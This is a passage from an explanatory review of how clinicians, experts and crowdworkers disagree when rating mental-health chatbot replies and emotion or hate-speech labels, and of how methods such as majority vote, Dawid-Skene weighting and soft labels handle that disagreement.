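| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
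| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

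The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight factors. Agreement was highest for active listening, but even there only about 30% of the variance in ratings reflected differences between replies. Any two psychiatrists gave the same score about a third of the time.

Disagreement also varied with the subject. Jafari and colleagues measured it as the average distance of a reply's three ratings from their mean. This distance was 0.598 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, but 0.461 for ADHD. Seven of the ten most contested replies concerned suicide or self-harm, although these topics made up a fifth of the set. The researchers call this a paradox, because safety constraints are clearer for suicide and guidance on ADHD is less prescriptive. They suggest that psychiatrists differ in how much risk they tolerate and how directive they think a chatbot should be.

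However, the gap between suicide and ADHD is only about a seventh of a point, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26, and it comes from 36 replies on each topic. The psychiatrists disagreed slightly more about replies on hallucinations (0.602) than about replies on suicide. The measure also doesn't account for how much the replies varied in quality. If nearly all the ADHD replies were harmless while the suicide replies ranged from excellent to dangerous, the psychiatrists could disagree more about the suicide replies even if they were just as good at telling better replies from worse ones.

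### How the psychiatrists explained their ratings

Jafari and colleagues identified three clinical frameworks from interviews of 45 to 60 minutes that each psychiatrist gave after rating the replies. Rater A put safety first and asked of every reply, "could this hurt someone?" A reply that avoided harm generally passed, even if it offered little therapeutic help. Rater B cared most about engagement, meaning whether the user would go on to seek help, and objected to replies "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Rater C emphasised culture and social setting, because advice that suits one community may be wrong for another and a chatbot lacks information about whom the user can turn to.

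Suppose a user admits to self-harm, and the chatbot replies with only the number of a crisis line. Rater A might accept the reply as safe. Rater B might mark it down as cold, and Rater C might ask whether this user could call without a relative finding out.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that the average of the three ratings represents nobody's clinical judgment. They doubt that more calibration would help, since prolonged discussion might only teach the psychiatrists to conform. Settling disputes by discussion also assumes that there is a correct answer. The researchers say the study proves that such disagreement can occur, and they call for replication with other panels.

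Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each framework is in the profession. Only one rater represents each framework, so we can't distinguish the effect of the culture-centred framework from Rater C's personal habits. Each psychiatrist rated each reply once, so we don't know how often they would give the same score again. The interviews came after the ratings, and people can often explain their decisions more coherently than they made them. Researchers could test the frameworks better by asking psychiatrists to state theirs before rating, then checking whether it predicts their scores.

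### Testing the three frameworks against the ratings

The ratings don't support Jafari and colleagues' interpretation of their main example, the boundaries factor. They take its negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low. However, Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%), and so barely ranked them. The researchers point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A rated 4, but C also gave a 2 to 89% of the rest. The intraclass correlation for boundaries is low but positive, whereas it would be negative if the psychiatrists had tended to rank the replies in opposite orders.

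Alpha is negative here mainly because of a large offset between raters, with Rater C averaging 1.69 points below Rater A. The variance between the three psychiatrists' averages is about 0.82, while the variance within one psychiatrist's boundaries scores was probably between 0.3 and 0.6. By a rough calculation from these figures, removing the offsets would raise the intraclass correlation from 0.087 to between 0.2 and 0.3, which is close to the figures for the other factors but still poor. Offsets explain much less of the disagreement about active listening, where the three averages were within 0.4 points of one another.

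The offset on boundaries seems to come from a real difference in standards. Rater C, the psychiatrist who insisted on an explicit reminder that the reply came from an AI, was surprised by how few replies gave one. The 28 replies that Rater C did not score 2 must have averaged about 3.6, which fits a rater applying a rule.

The rubric may have caused part of the conflict, though. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as a clear statement of the chatbot's role with a recommendation of professional care where needed. It has no score for a reply that contains no disclaimer but doesn't overstep. Rater C seems to have followed the first half of the description of a 2, and Rater A the second half. One more line in the rubric could have specified how to score such replies, even if the raters still disagreed about whether the line was right.

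The harm ratings are a bigger problem for the account of Rater C. In their results, Jafari and colleagues write that higher scores on the two harm factors meant more potential harm, and they infer that C considered the replies more dangerous and less therapeutic than the other raters did. But the rubric in their appendix defines 5 as no foreseeable harm. On that scale, C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 mean that C saw the least harm of the three raters, despite being the strictest on boundaries and empathy. C could have used the scale backwards, but would then have considered most of the replies likely to cause death or irreversible harm, which is hard to believe when the other two rated them around 4.

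On this reading, the ratings fit the frameworks less neatly. The engagement-centred Rater B saw more potential harm than the safety-first Rater A, perhaps because B counted driving a user away as harm. The study shows that three qualified psychiatrists disagreed widely, and it gives good evidence that they applied different standards to disclaimers. The evidence that three coherent frameworks shaped their ratings on all eight factors is weaker.

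### Communication experts and crowdworkers

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found much more agreement, with a median weighted kappa of 0.58 between experts. Three communication experts rated 200 text conversations in which one party described a personal problem and a human supporter responded. Two of the experts were senior professors, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They rated each conversation using one of four sets of questions, which together contained 21 questions on scales of three, five or seven points.

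The next table shows eight of the 21 questions. The first column of figures compares the experts with one another, and the other two compare the experts' median rating with the ratings from the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro and from crowdworkers.

| What the raters judged | Between experts | Experts and model | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
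| Tries to explore the person's feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Shows understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicates an understanding of feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Uses fluent language | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

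The experts agreed most about visible behaviour, such as giving advice or asking questions, and much less about whether the supporter had communicated an understanding of the person's feelings. Kumar and colleagues explain that raters can't see intentions in a transcript, so questions that depend on intentions encourage guessing.

This explanation doesn't cover every result. The experts agreed fairly well about whether a reply would make someone feel understood, which a transcript also doesn't show. That question was one of nine, and the experts' answers to eight of them overlapped so much that they may have been rating a single general impression. Agreement on fluency was among the lowest even though fluency is easy to see, probably because most of the replies were fluent and the experts had little to distinguish.

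Crowdworkers agreed poorly with the experts (median kappa 0.33) and gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter told a person in difficulty that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. Of four crowdworkers, one thought the reply validated the person's emotions, another thought it encouraged the person to say more, a third thought it showed understanding, and only the fourth called it dismissive.

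Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the experts, with a median kappa of 0.60, but the comparison favoured it. Kumar and colleagues compared its ratings with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's rating. They also gave the model a detailed guide to empathic communication and three conversations scored by experts. It was still poor at recognising when a supporter dismissed someone's emotions, and that failure matters more than most in emotional support.

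Experts can agree with each other and still judge replies differently from the recipients. For six of the questions, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received. Their ratings matched the crowdworkers' (median kappa 0.33) better than the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowdworkers both inflate their ratings because they want to be agreeable. A shared tendency to score high would raise the weighted kappa between the two groups, but the experts may also have overlooked something the recipients valued.

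The three experts were among the study's authors, so they may have had more in common than outside experts would. But they received little training for the task, and the researchers regard the experts' agreement as a lower bound, citing trained coders who reached an alpha of 0.73 with another scheme for judging supportive messages.

### Clinicians judging whether a reply is safe

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists made a simpler judgment about whether a reply was desirable or undesirable, and they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies from the then-new GPT-5 and earlier models in difficult conversations about severe mental illness, suicide or emotional reliance on a chatbot.

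OpenAI calls this "fair" reliability but gives no figure corrected for chance. If the clinicians considered half the replies undesirable, 71% to 77% agreement would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they considered only one in five undesirable, kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28, about as low as the psychiatrists' agreement in the study by Jafari and colleagues.

The clinicians also found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Averages over hundreds of replies can reveal a difference this large even when clinicians often disagree about individual replies, but a reward model learns from the labels on individual replies.

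Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) found higher agreement in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, a study of chatbot replies to users with psychosis. They took 16 descriptions of delusions or hallucinations from the clinical literature, rewrote them as messages to a chatbot and collected replies from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies, such as whether it validated the delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Their kappa over all 448 judgments was 0.80.

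Neither rater had clinical training. Psychologists and psychiatrists had helped write the questions, and the team had reworded the ones the raters disagreed on in a trial. The result therefore shows that two people can apply the same clinically informed criteria consistently, but not that clinicians would choose those criteria.

Combining seven questions in one kappa can also exaggerate agreement. Suppose two raters answer at random, each saying "yes" 95% of the time on one question and 5% of the time on another. Kappa is zero for each question, but when the questions are combined, the raters agree on 90.5% of answers, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.81. The real raters were certainly not answering at random, but their agreement probably varied a good deal between questions. Reese and colleagues took the majority vote of three language models, which matched the human consensus almost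 perfectly on missing referrals (0.97) but poorly on whether a reply embellished the delusion (0.34).

Licensed clinicians can reach similar levels of agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians from a pool of six rated each of 90 simulated conversations, most of which involved a user at some risk of suicide. They judged five aspects of safety, including whether the chatbot noticed the risk and guided the user to human help. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians agreed on 75% of the individual judgments.

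This is a striking contrast with the study by Jafari and colleagues, in which suicide was one of the topics psychiatrists disagreed about most. But the clinicians here had considerable help. They completed a form with 30 specific items, and the researchers checked their agreement after every 30 conversations and gave them feedback. All six worked for Spring Health, the company that had developed the rubric. Some matches were also automatic, because once a clinician decided a user had shown no sign of risk, the other four ratings became "not relevant".

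### Why agreement differs so much between studies

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | Eight qualities of chatbot replies | Five points | ICC 0.087 to 0.295 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Three communication experts | 21 questions about human support | Three, five or seven points | Median weighted kappa 0.58 |
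| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Whether a reply was desirable | Two options | 71% to 77%, not corrected for chance |
| Reese and colleagues | Two people without clinical training | Seven criteria for replies to psychosis | Yes or no | Kappa 0.80 |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Three clinicians per conversation | Five aspects of safety | Four categories | Alpha 0.77 |

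Some of the variation in agreement comes from the statistic and the scale. Two people have fewer ways to disagree when they choose between "desirable" and "undesirable" than when they choose among five points. Statistics also differ in whether they count it as disagreement when one rater scores consistently higher than another. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with human raters who had psychiatric training, all scoring the empathy of nine chatbots. The language models ranked the chatbots much as the human raters did, with consistency ICCs of 0.84 to 0.91, but their scores averaged 0.58 to 0.82 points higher, so ICCs for absolute agreement were only 0.29 to 0.50.

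The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the replies differ in quality. Suppose disagreement between raters contributes a variance of 0.5. If the variance in reply quality is 0.2, the correlation is 0.2 / 0.7, or 0.29. If the variance in quality is 1.0, the correlation rises to 0.67, even though the raters disagree just as much. The supporters studied by Kumar and colleagues were ordinary people whose replies ranged from skilled to dismissive, while the psychiatrists rated capable chatbots whose harm scores averaged 3.94 or more.

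The data from Badawi and colleagues show this effect. On guidance, the chatbots' average human ratings ranged from 3.07 to 4.51, and the language models' consistency with the human raters was at least 0.85. On safety, the averages ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, and consistency was 0.26 to 0.69. Newer models have since replaced the chatbots tested in all these studies. If the newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, the same clinicians could get lower coefficients just because the replies are more alike.

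Clinicians may also find it easier to assess a person than a reply. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists used a written rubric to rate the suicide risk in 20 online posts and reached weighted kappas of 0.94 to 0.96. The sample was small, but their ratings never differed by more than one level on the four-level scale. Psychiatrists estimate suicide risk as part of their work, but few have been trained to say how a chatbot should respond to it.

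The rubric probably has the largest influence on agreement. Raters tend to agree more when they rate specific behaviour. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports agreement of 0.82 on whether a reply named a specific resource, such as a crisis line, and 0.64 on whether it directly recognised the risk. Recent evaluations have taken this approach further. For *K-Bench* (2026), for example, clinicians filled in 107 rubric cells per conversation, mostly with "yes", "partly" or "no".

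A detailed rubric can also settle a disagreement about standards before rating begins. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a chatbot that never mentions its AI status receives the rating "suboptimal but low potential for harm". A clinician with Rater C's views and one with Rater A's could both apply that rule and give the same rating, because the people who wrote the rubric would already have decided whether a disclaimer is essential.

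Rubric writers also disagree. OpenAI published a reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts as an example of good behaviour. ChatGPT tells the user that no outside force can do this, suggests exercises to calm the panic and asks what feels most frightening. Under the criteria used by Reese and colleagues, the reply would probably fail on three counts, because it challenges the delusion, gives practical advice and encourages the user to continue the conversation. If two teams of raters were each trained on one of these standards, the raters within each team could agree almost perfectly while the two teams reached opposite verdicts on the reply.

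## What is lost when labels are combined

Researchers can combine annotators' answers in several ways, and each discards different information. For example, if a developer pooled the ratings of two teams that had used different rubrics, a majority vote would return the larger team's verdict, and the resulting label would not show that the rubrics differed.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What can't be recovered |
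|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label per annotator | The label that more than half chose | The minority's labels and the size of the majority |
| Union | One or more labels per annotator | Every label that anyone chose | How many annotators chose each label |
| Mean score | Numerical ratings | Their average | Whether the raters agreed, and which of them were severe |
| Discussion | Separate labels and the annotators' reasons | One agreed label | Who changed their answer, and why |
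| Dropping items without a majority | All the items | A smaller set with a clear label for each item | The contested items |
| Weighting by estimated accuracy | Labels with annotator identifiers | A probable true label for each item | Whether an outvoted annotator made a mistake or had a different standard |

### Votes, unions, averages and discussion

Some researchers accept a label only if more than half the annotators chose it, while others accept whichever label has the most votes (the plurality rule). *Estimating the Uncertainty in Emotion Class Labels with Utterance-Specific Dirichlet Priors* (2022) reports that in IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted dialogues, all the annotators chose the same emotion for just under a quarter of the utterances, and two-thirds of the annotators agreed on about half. When only the majority label is kept, a model's training data doesn't show which utterances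 the annotators disagreed on.

The union of all annotators' labels keeps the dissenting ones but can produce a reading that no annotator gave. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* lists the labels for a passage in *The Old Man and the Sea* in which the old man says he tries not to borrow because borrowing leads to begging. One annotator chose fear, sadness and trust, another chose only disgust, and the third chose anticipation, joy and trust. The union contains six of the eight available emotions, although nobody chose more than three. It also gives trust, with two votes, the same status as disgust, with one. A union includes any label chosen by a misclick, and adding annotators can lengthen the list but never shorten it.

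Averages also hide how much raters disagree. If four people rate the sadness of a text from 0 to 3, the ratings 1, 1, 2, 2 and the ratings 0, 0, 3, 3 both average 1.5. The first group sees mild to moderate sadness, while the second is divided over whether there is any. Averages also depend on who rated each item. If one of a reply's three raters always scores two points lower than the others, that reply's average is two-thirds of a point lower than it would be with a typical third rater. Researchers can correct for this if they know who gave each rating, but not from the averages alone.

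Annotators who discuss a label can use information that would be lost in a vote. If two annotators overlooked the "not" in a sentence, the third can point it out and change the result. But an agreed label doesn't show whether a dissenter was convinced or just gave way to a senior colleague. A team can avoid most of this loss by saving everyone's separate labels before the discussion starts.

### What the separate labels show

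Öhman and colleagues looked for patterns in annotators' separate labels for the Hemingway novel, BRIGHTER and GoEmotions. The two of the novel's three annotators who labelled most of it entered the same first emotion for 42% of the sentences and shared at least one emotion for 62%, so they partly agreed on some sentences where their first emotions differed.

Their remaining differences often involved the same pairs of emotions. When Annotator 1 chose anger, Annotator 3 was 2.41 times as likely as usual to choose disgust, a ratio called lift. Each annotator also chose anger and disgust together more often than chance would predict, with lifts of 2.31 and 1.24. The two categories seem to overlap, so an annotator who has to pick one may be choosing almost arbitrarily.

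When Annotator 1 chose fear, Annotator 3 was more likely than usual to choose anticipation (lift 1.52), but each of them combined the two labels less often than expected by chance (0.88 and 0.80). The annotators therefore seem to have treated fear and anticipation as competing readings of a sentence, whereas they often saw both anger and disgust in the same sentence.

Annotators also differed in which emotions they assigned together. Annotator 1 never gave a sentence both anger and joy, while Annotator 3 combined them more often than expected by chance (1.31). They may have disagreed about whether the two emotions are compatible, but Annotator 3 also used slightly more labels per sentence overall (2.21 against 2.06).

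GoEmotions has enough raters to separate these explanations. Öhman and colleagues compared 76 of them with other people who had labelled the same comments. Half were within about 0.1 labels per comment of the others' average, but one rater used almost two more. Even after the researchers allowed for how many labels each rater tended to use, some raters readily combined one pair of neighbouring emotions, such as sadness and grief, but kept another pair separate.

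Blank answers can look like disagreement too. Annotator 2 labelled only 184 of the novel's 1,677 sentences and left most of the rest blank, although there was a separate option for "no emotion". If blanks count as "no emotion", Annotator 2 seems to contradict the others throughout the book. GoEmotions raters could mark a comment as very unclear, which, unlike a blank, means that the rater read the comment and could not decide. Some raters never used this option, and one used it for about 12.6% of their comments.

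BRIGHTER's ratings from 0 to 3 let researchers measure disagreement about whether an emotion is present separately from disagreement about how strong it is. Disagreement about presence was about twice as high for fear as for anger on the measure that Öhman and colleagues used. This doesn't prove that fear is harder to recognise, because a rare emotion will get a unanimous 0 for most texts and so appear less contested. Among annotators who agreed that an emotion was present, disagreement about its strength was similar for all six emotions.

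These patterns don't show why annotators disagreed in any particular case. For instance, Öhman and colleagues note that choosing anger might make an annotator think of disgust and add it too. Researchers could test this by changing the order in which annotators consider the emotions, but only if they keep each annotator's labels.

### Different answers with the same vote shares

Researchers can record the share of annotators who chose each emotion and use these shares as soft labels, instead of choosing a single label. Soft labels preserve how much the annotators disagreed, but not why. Öhman and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical sets of answers.

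| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Share for fear | Share for anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | Fear and anticipation | Fear | No emotion | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Set B | Fear | Fear | Anticipation | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Set C | Fear and anticipation | Fear | Blank | 2/3 if the blank counts as "no" | 1/3 if the blank counts as "no" |

In set A, one annotator sees anticipation alongside fear, and another sees no emotion. In set B, every annotator sees an emotion, but Annotator 3 sees anticipation instead of fear. In set C, both annotators who answered chose fear, and the third left the item blank. Excluding the blank would change the shares to 1 for fear and 1/2 for anticipation.

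For all three sets, a majority vote returns fear, and a union returns both fear and anticipation. Someone who receives only the shares can't tell whether they reflect a blend of emotions, two competing readings or a missing answer.

### Dropping items without a majority

Chou calculated how much data researchers lose from four widely used speech datasets when they discard recordings without a clear label. CREMA-D, MSP-IMPROV and IEMOCAP contain acted speech.

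| Dataset | Recordings lost if a label needs more than half the votes | Recordings lost if it needs only the most votes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP-IMPROV | 9% | 5% |
| IEMOCAP | 31% | 25% |
| CREMA-D | 36% | 9% |
| MSP-Podcast | 45% | 20% |

For MSP-Podcast, even the more lenient rule removes about 18,000 of 90,978 recordings. It removes about half of all ratings, because the minority's votes on the remaining recordings are also discarded. When Chou also counted the secondary emotions that annotators had ticked and required a label to have more than half the votes, 92% of the recordings were removed.

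Discarding contested items makes annotators look more accurate without improving anyone's judgment. By Giordano and colleagues' figures, keeping only the clips in Emozionalmente, the Italian speech dataset, on which at least three of the five listeners agreed would remove 1,131 of the 6,902 clips. The listeners' most common answer would then match the intended emotion for 83.6% of the remaining clips, compared with 79.1% of the full set.

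Filtering out ambiguous clips can also make models look better. Models trained on the listeners' most common answer did far better on unanimous test clips than on tied ones, where they matched the chosen label only 48% of the time. Dropping the tied clips would raise the models' average score, but a system in use would still have to process ambiguous speech.

In the Hemingway annotations, agreement between Annotators 1 and 2, measured by F1 and averaged over the eight emotions, was 0.08 when Annotator 2's blanks were counted as "no emotion" and 0.39 on the 184 sentences that Annotator 2 had labelled. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* takes this as evidence that most of the apparent disagreement came from missing answers. But agreement between Annotators 1 and 3, which doesn't use Annotator 2's answers, also rose on those sentences, from 0.38 to 0.49. The 184 sentences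 must have been easier to agree on, so 0.39 can't be read as the agreement Annotator 2 would have reached on the whole book.

Suicide or self-harm was the subject of most of the chatbot replies that divided the three psychiatrists most sharply. A developer of an emotional support chatbot who filtered out the most contested replies would leave the reward model with fewer examples of the conversations in which a bad reply could do the most harm.

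### Where combining labels helps

Combining labels works well when disagreement comes from slips. Suppose three annotators choose between two labels, one of which is correct, and each independently gets 10% of items wrong. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two err on the same item, which happens 2.8% of the time. Emozionalmente shows a similar gain with real listeners, whose most common answer matched the intended emotion more often than their individual answers did.

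Collecting more ratings doesn't settle every disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes a study in which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked annotators to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators continued to disagree as the researchers collected more ratings, so random error couldn't explain all of the disagreement.

Even when disagreement persists, some uses require one answer. A chatbot either shows a crisis line or doesn't, and a search for angry recordings has to include or exclude each clip. Majority voting is also easy and works with standard training software. Its main drawback is the loss of individual answers, which a team can avoid by keeping them alongside the single published label. Öhman and colleagues recommend storing each annotator's original ratings under an anonymous identifier and marking blanks separately from "no emotion". Other researchers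 can then combine the ratings by a different rule.

### Weighting annotators by estimated accuracy

A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each annotator's error rates without an answer key. They developed it for patient records, and researchers now use it in many fields. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, applied it to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health.

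The method assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes directly. Each annotator has a table of probabilities for the labels they give when the true label is, say, anger or sadness. The method also assumes that, once the true label is fixed, annotators make their errors independently. The probability that an item's true label is k is then proportional to:

πₖ × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × … × θⱼ(k, yⱼ)

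Here πₖ is the share of all items whose true label is k, y₁ is the first annotator's label for the item, and θ₁(k, y₁) is the probability that this annotator gives that label when the truth is k. The other terms are the same probabilities for the remaining annotators, up to annotator J. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

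One reliable annotator can therefore outweigh two unreliable ones. Suppose half of all replies are truly unsafe. An annotator who is right 90% of the time calls a reply unsafe, and two who are each right 60% of the time call it safe. The probability of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the reply is unsafe and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is safe. The method gives a probability of 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80% that the reply is unsafe.

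When a true label exists, Dawid and Skene's method can recover it more often than majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom tended to give wrong answers. With three annotators per item, Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.2% of the true labels and majority vote recovered 81.2%. Without the two bad annotators, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

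Assuming that each item has one true label can be misleading when annotators have different standards. Suppose 20 people, each assumed to be right 70% of the time, vote 13 to 7 that a reply is unsafe. If safe and unsafe replies are equally common, the method gives a 99.4% probability that the reply is unsafe. That figure would be justified if the seven had made mistakes, but if they have a different view of safety, it hides the disagreement of 35% of the annotators.

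*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) reports this effect in two sets of safety ratings with many raters per item. The method assigned more than 99% confidence to its answers for 92% of the items in one set and 98% in the other. It also estimated that raters recognised truly safe items only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 78% to 83% for unsafe ones. Kohli interprets this as legitimate disagreement that the method wrongly treated as incompetence. The ratings can't prove that interpretation, and Kohli acknowledges that someone who believes each item has a true label could defend the method's confident answers.

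The three psychiatrists' ratings show what could happen in clinical work. Rater C gave a 2 for boundaries to 96% of the replies that Rater A scored 4, and to 89% of the rest. If Rater A's 4s identified the truly good replies, a 2 from Rater C would multiply the odds that a reply was good by only 1.08. The method would therefore give almost no weight to Rater C, whose main complaint was that nearly all the replies lacked an explicit disclaimer.

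Some projects combine weighting with filtering. *Large Raw Emotional Dataset with Aggregation Mechanism* (2022) presents a speech dataset whose labels were combined using Dawid and Skene's method with a confidence threshold of 0.9. The dataset also includes each annotator's original label, so other researchers can see what the threshold removed.

### A contested boundary in hate speech

Annotators also apply different standards when they label hate speech. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. They also disagreed on 950 test posts, and on 42.6% of these they were split only between hate speech and offensive. If the disagreements were spread evenly over the three possible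 pairs of labels, at most a third would be of this kind, so the concentration is clear but moderate.

The crowdworkers had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. At this boundary, the highlights overlapped about as much between people who chose different labels (0.59 on average) as between people who chose the same one (0.57). Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the crowdworkers read the posts properly but had different thresholds for hate speech. The overlap is good evidence against inattention, though someone who had misunderstood the definition of hate speech would probably highlight the same words too.

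A language model trained on the majority labels matched them for 80% of the posts on which annotators agreed and 58% of the others. The drop partly reflects how unstable the labels are. When three annotators split two to one, one chosen at random matches the majority only 67% of the time. More worryingly, the model's average confidence was 0.71 when it was wrong about posts on the boundary between hate speech and offensive language.

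Muhumuza and colleagues also trained one model on soft labels and another with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. Neither was more accurate on the contested posts, though both were less confident in their errors at the boundary (0.65 and 0.50). The researchers infer that the problem has to be solved before training, for instance by having annotators rate harm on a graded scale. But they scored all three models against the majority label, so a model that correctly predicted a two-to-one split got no credit for predicting the minority's share. A graded scale may not help much, since the psychiatrists disagreed widely on a five-point one.

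Muhumuza and colleagues suggest that reward models could have the same problem, because reducing people's preferences to a single score may make the models most overconfident where people disagree. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test any reward models.

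## Models that predict the spread of emotion labels

A model trained on majority labels learns to predict the most common answer. Researchers can use the same annotations to train it to predict the distribution of people's answers, such as "60% sad, 20% angry, 20% neutral". The four main approaches differ in what the model learns to reproduce.

| Approach | Training target | Usual loss | Output |
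|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | The share of annotators who chose each emotion | Cross-entropy or KL divergence | One probability per emotion |
| Beta distribution | The mean and standard deviation of the ratings | Squared error | A curve over the rating scale |
| Dirichlet distribution | The number of votes for each emotion | Negative log-probability of the votes | Expected shares, and how far the votes may stray from them |
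| Annotator models | Each annotator's own label | Cross-entropy for each annotator who labelled the item | A predicted label for each annotator |

### Soft labels

Suppose three annotators hear sadness in a clip, one hears anger and one hears nothing in particular. The soft label for sad, angry and neutral is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). During training, a loss function measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from these shares:

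cross-entropy = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ

KL divergence = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of annotators who chose emotion k, and qₖ is the model's probability for it. A model that predicts the annotators' shares exactly, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), has a cross-entropy of 0.95 and a KL divergence of 0. A more confident model that predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) does worse on both measures (1.26 and 0.31). If the target were the majority label, only the probability for sadness would count, and the more confident model would have the lower loss (0.11 against 0.51).

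Cross-entropy and KL divergence differ by a constant, here 0.95, that depends only on the votes, so minimising either should produce the same model. In speech experiments on IEMOCAP, however, Chou found that models trained with cross-entropy were closer to the listeners' votes, with a KL divergence of 0.138, against 0.214 for models trained with KL divergence. Both used the same targets, so something else about the training must have differed. Models trained on hard labels, meaning one winning emotion per clip, scored 0.182.

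A soft label doesn't record which rater cast each vote, and this omission can mislead later analysis. In *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) studied how one emotion follows another in EmotionLines, a set of dialogues with five raters per utterance. The raters disagreed on 72.6% of the utterances. For each pair of neighbouring utterances, Inoshita and Ueno multiplied the vote shares for every combination of emotions, then added up the results. By this count, anger followed disgust almost twice as often as expected.

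If three of five raters hear anger in both of two utterances and the other two hear disgust in both, no rater has heard a change. Yet multiplying the proportions gives 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) for a shift from anger to disgust and another 0.24 for a shift from disgust to anger. Annotators often confuse these two emotions, so some of the apparent shifts may just be steady disagreement between raters.

### How the choice of score changes the winner

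*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* trained BERT, a small language model, on the annotations of *The Old Man and the Sea* with three targets. The hard target was the union of the annotators' labels. One soft target used each emotion's share of the votes, and the other weighted each vote by how intense the annotator had rated the emotion. Because annotators could choose several emotions, the model made a separate yes-or-no prediction for each one.

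| Training target | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | Cross-entropy with soft labels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Union of labels | 0.616 | 0.681 |
| Vote shares | 0.589 | 0.577 |
| Vote shares weighted by intensity | 0.607 | 0.548 |

Training on the hard target gave better F1, while training on the soft targets gave better cross-entropy. To calculate F1, the researchers converted each probability to a yes or no and compared it with the union of labels, so a model gets no credit for predicting that only one annotator in three would see fear. Cross-entropy rewards this prediction because it compares the probabilities with the soft labels.

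The differences in F1 come from a single training run and could be due to chance. Annotators chose about two of the eight emotions for each sentence, so a model that ignored the text and gave every emotion a probability of 0.25 would have a cross-entropy of roughly 0.57. The model trained on plain vote shares did no better, and the hard-label model did worse. Soft labels made BERT less overconfident, but there is little sign that it learned which sentences divide annotators.

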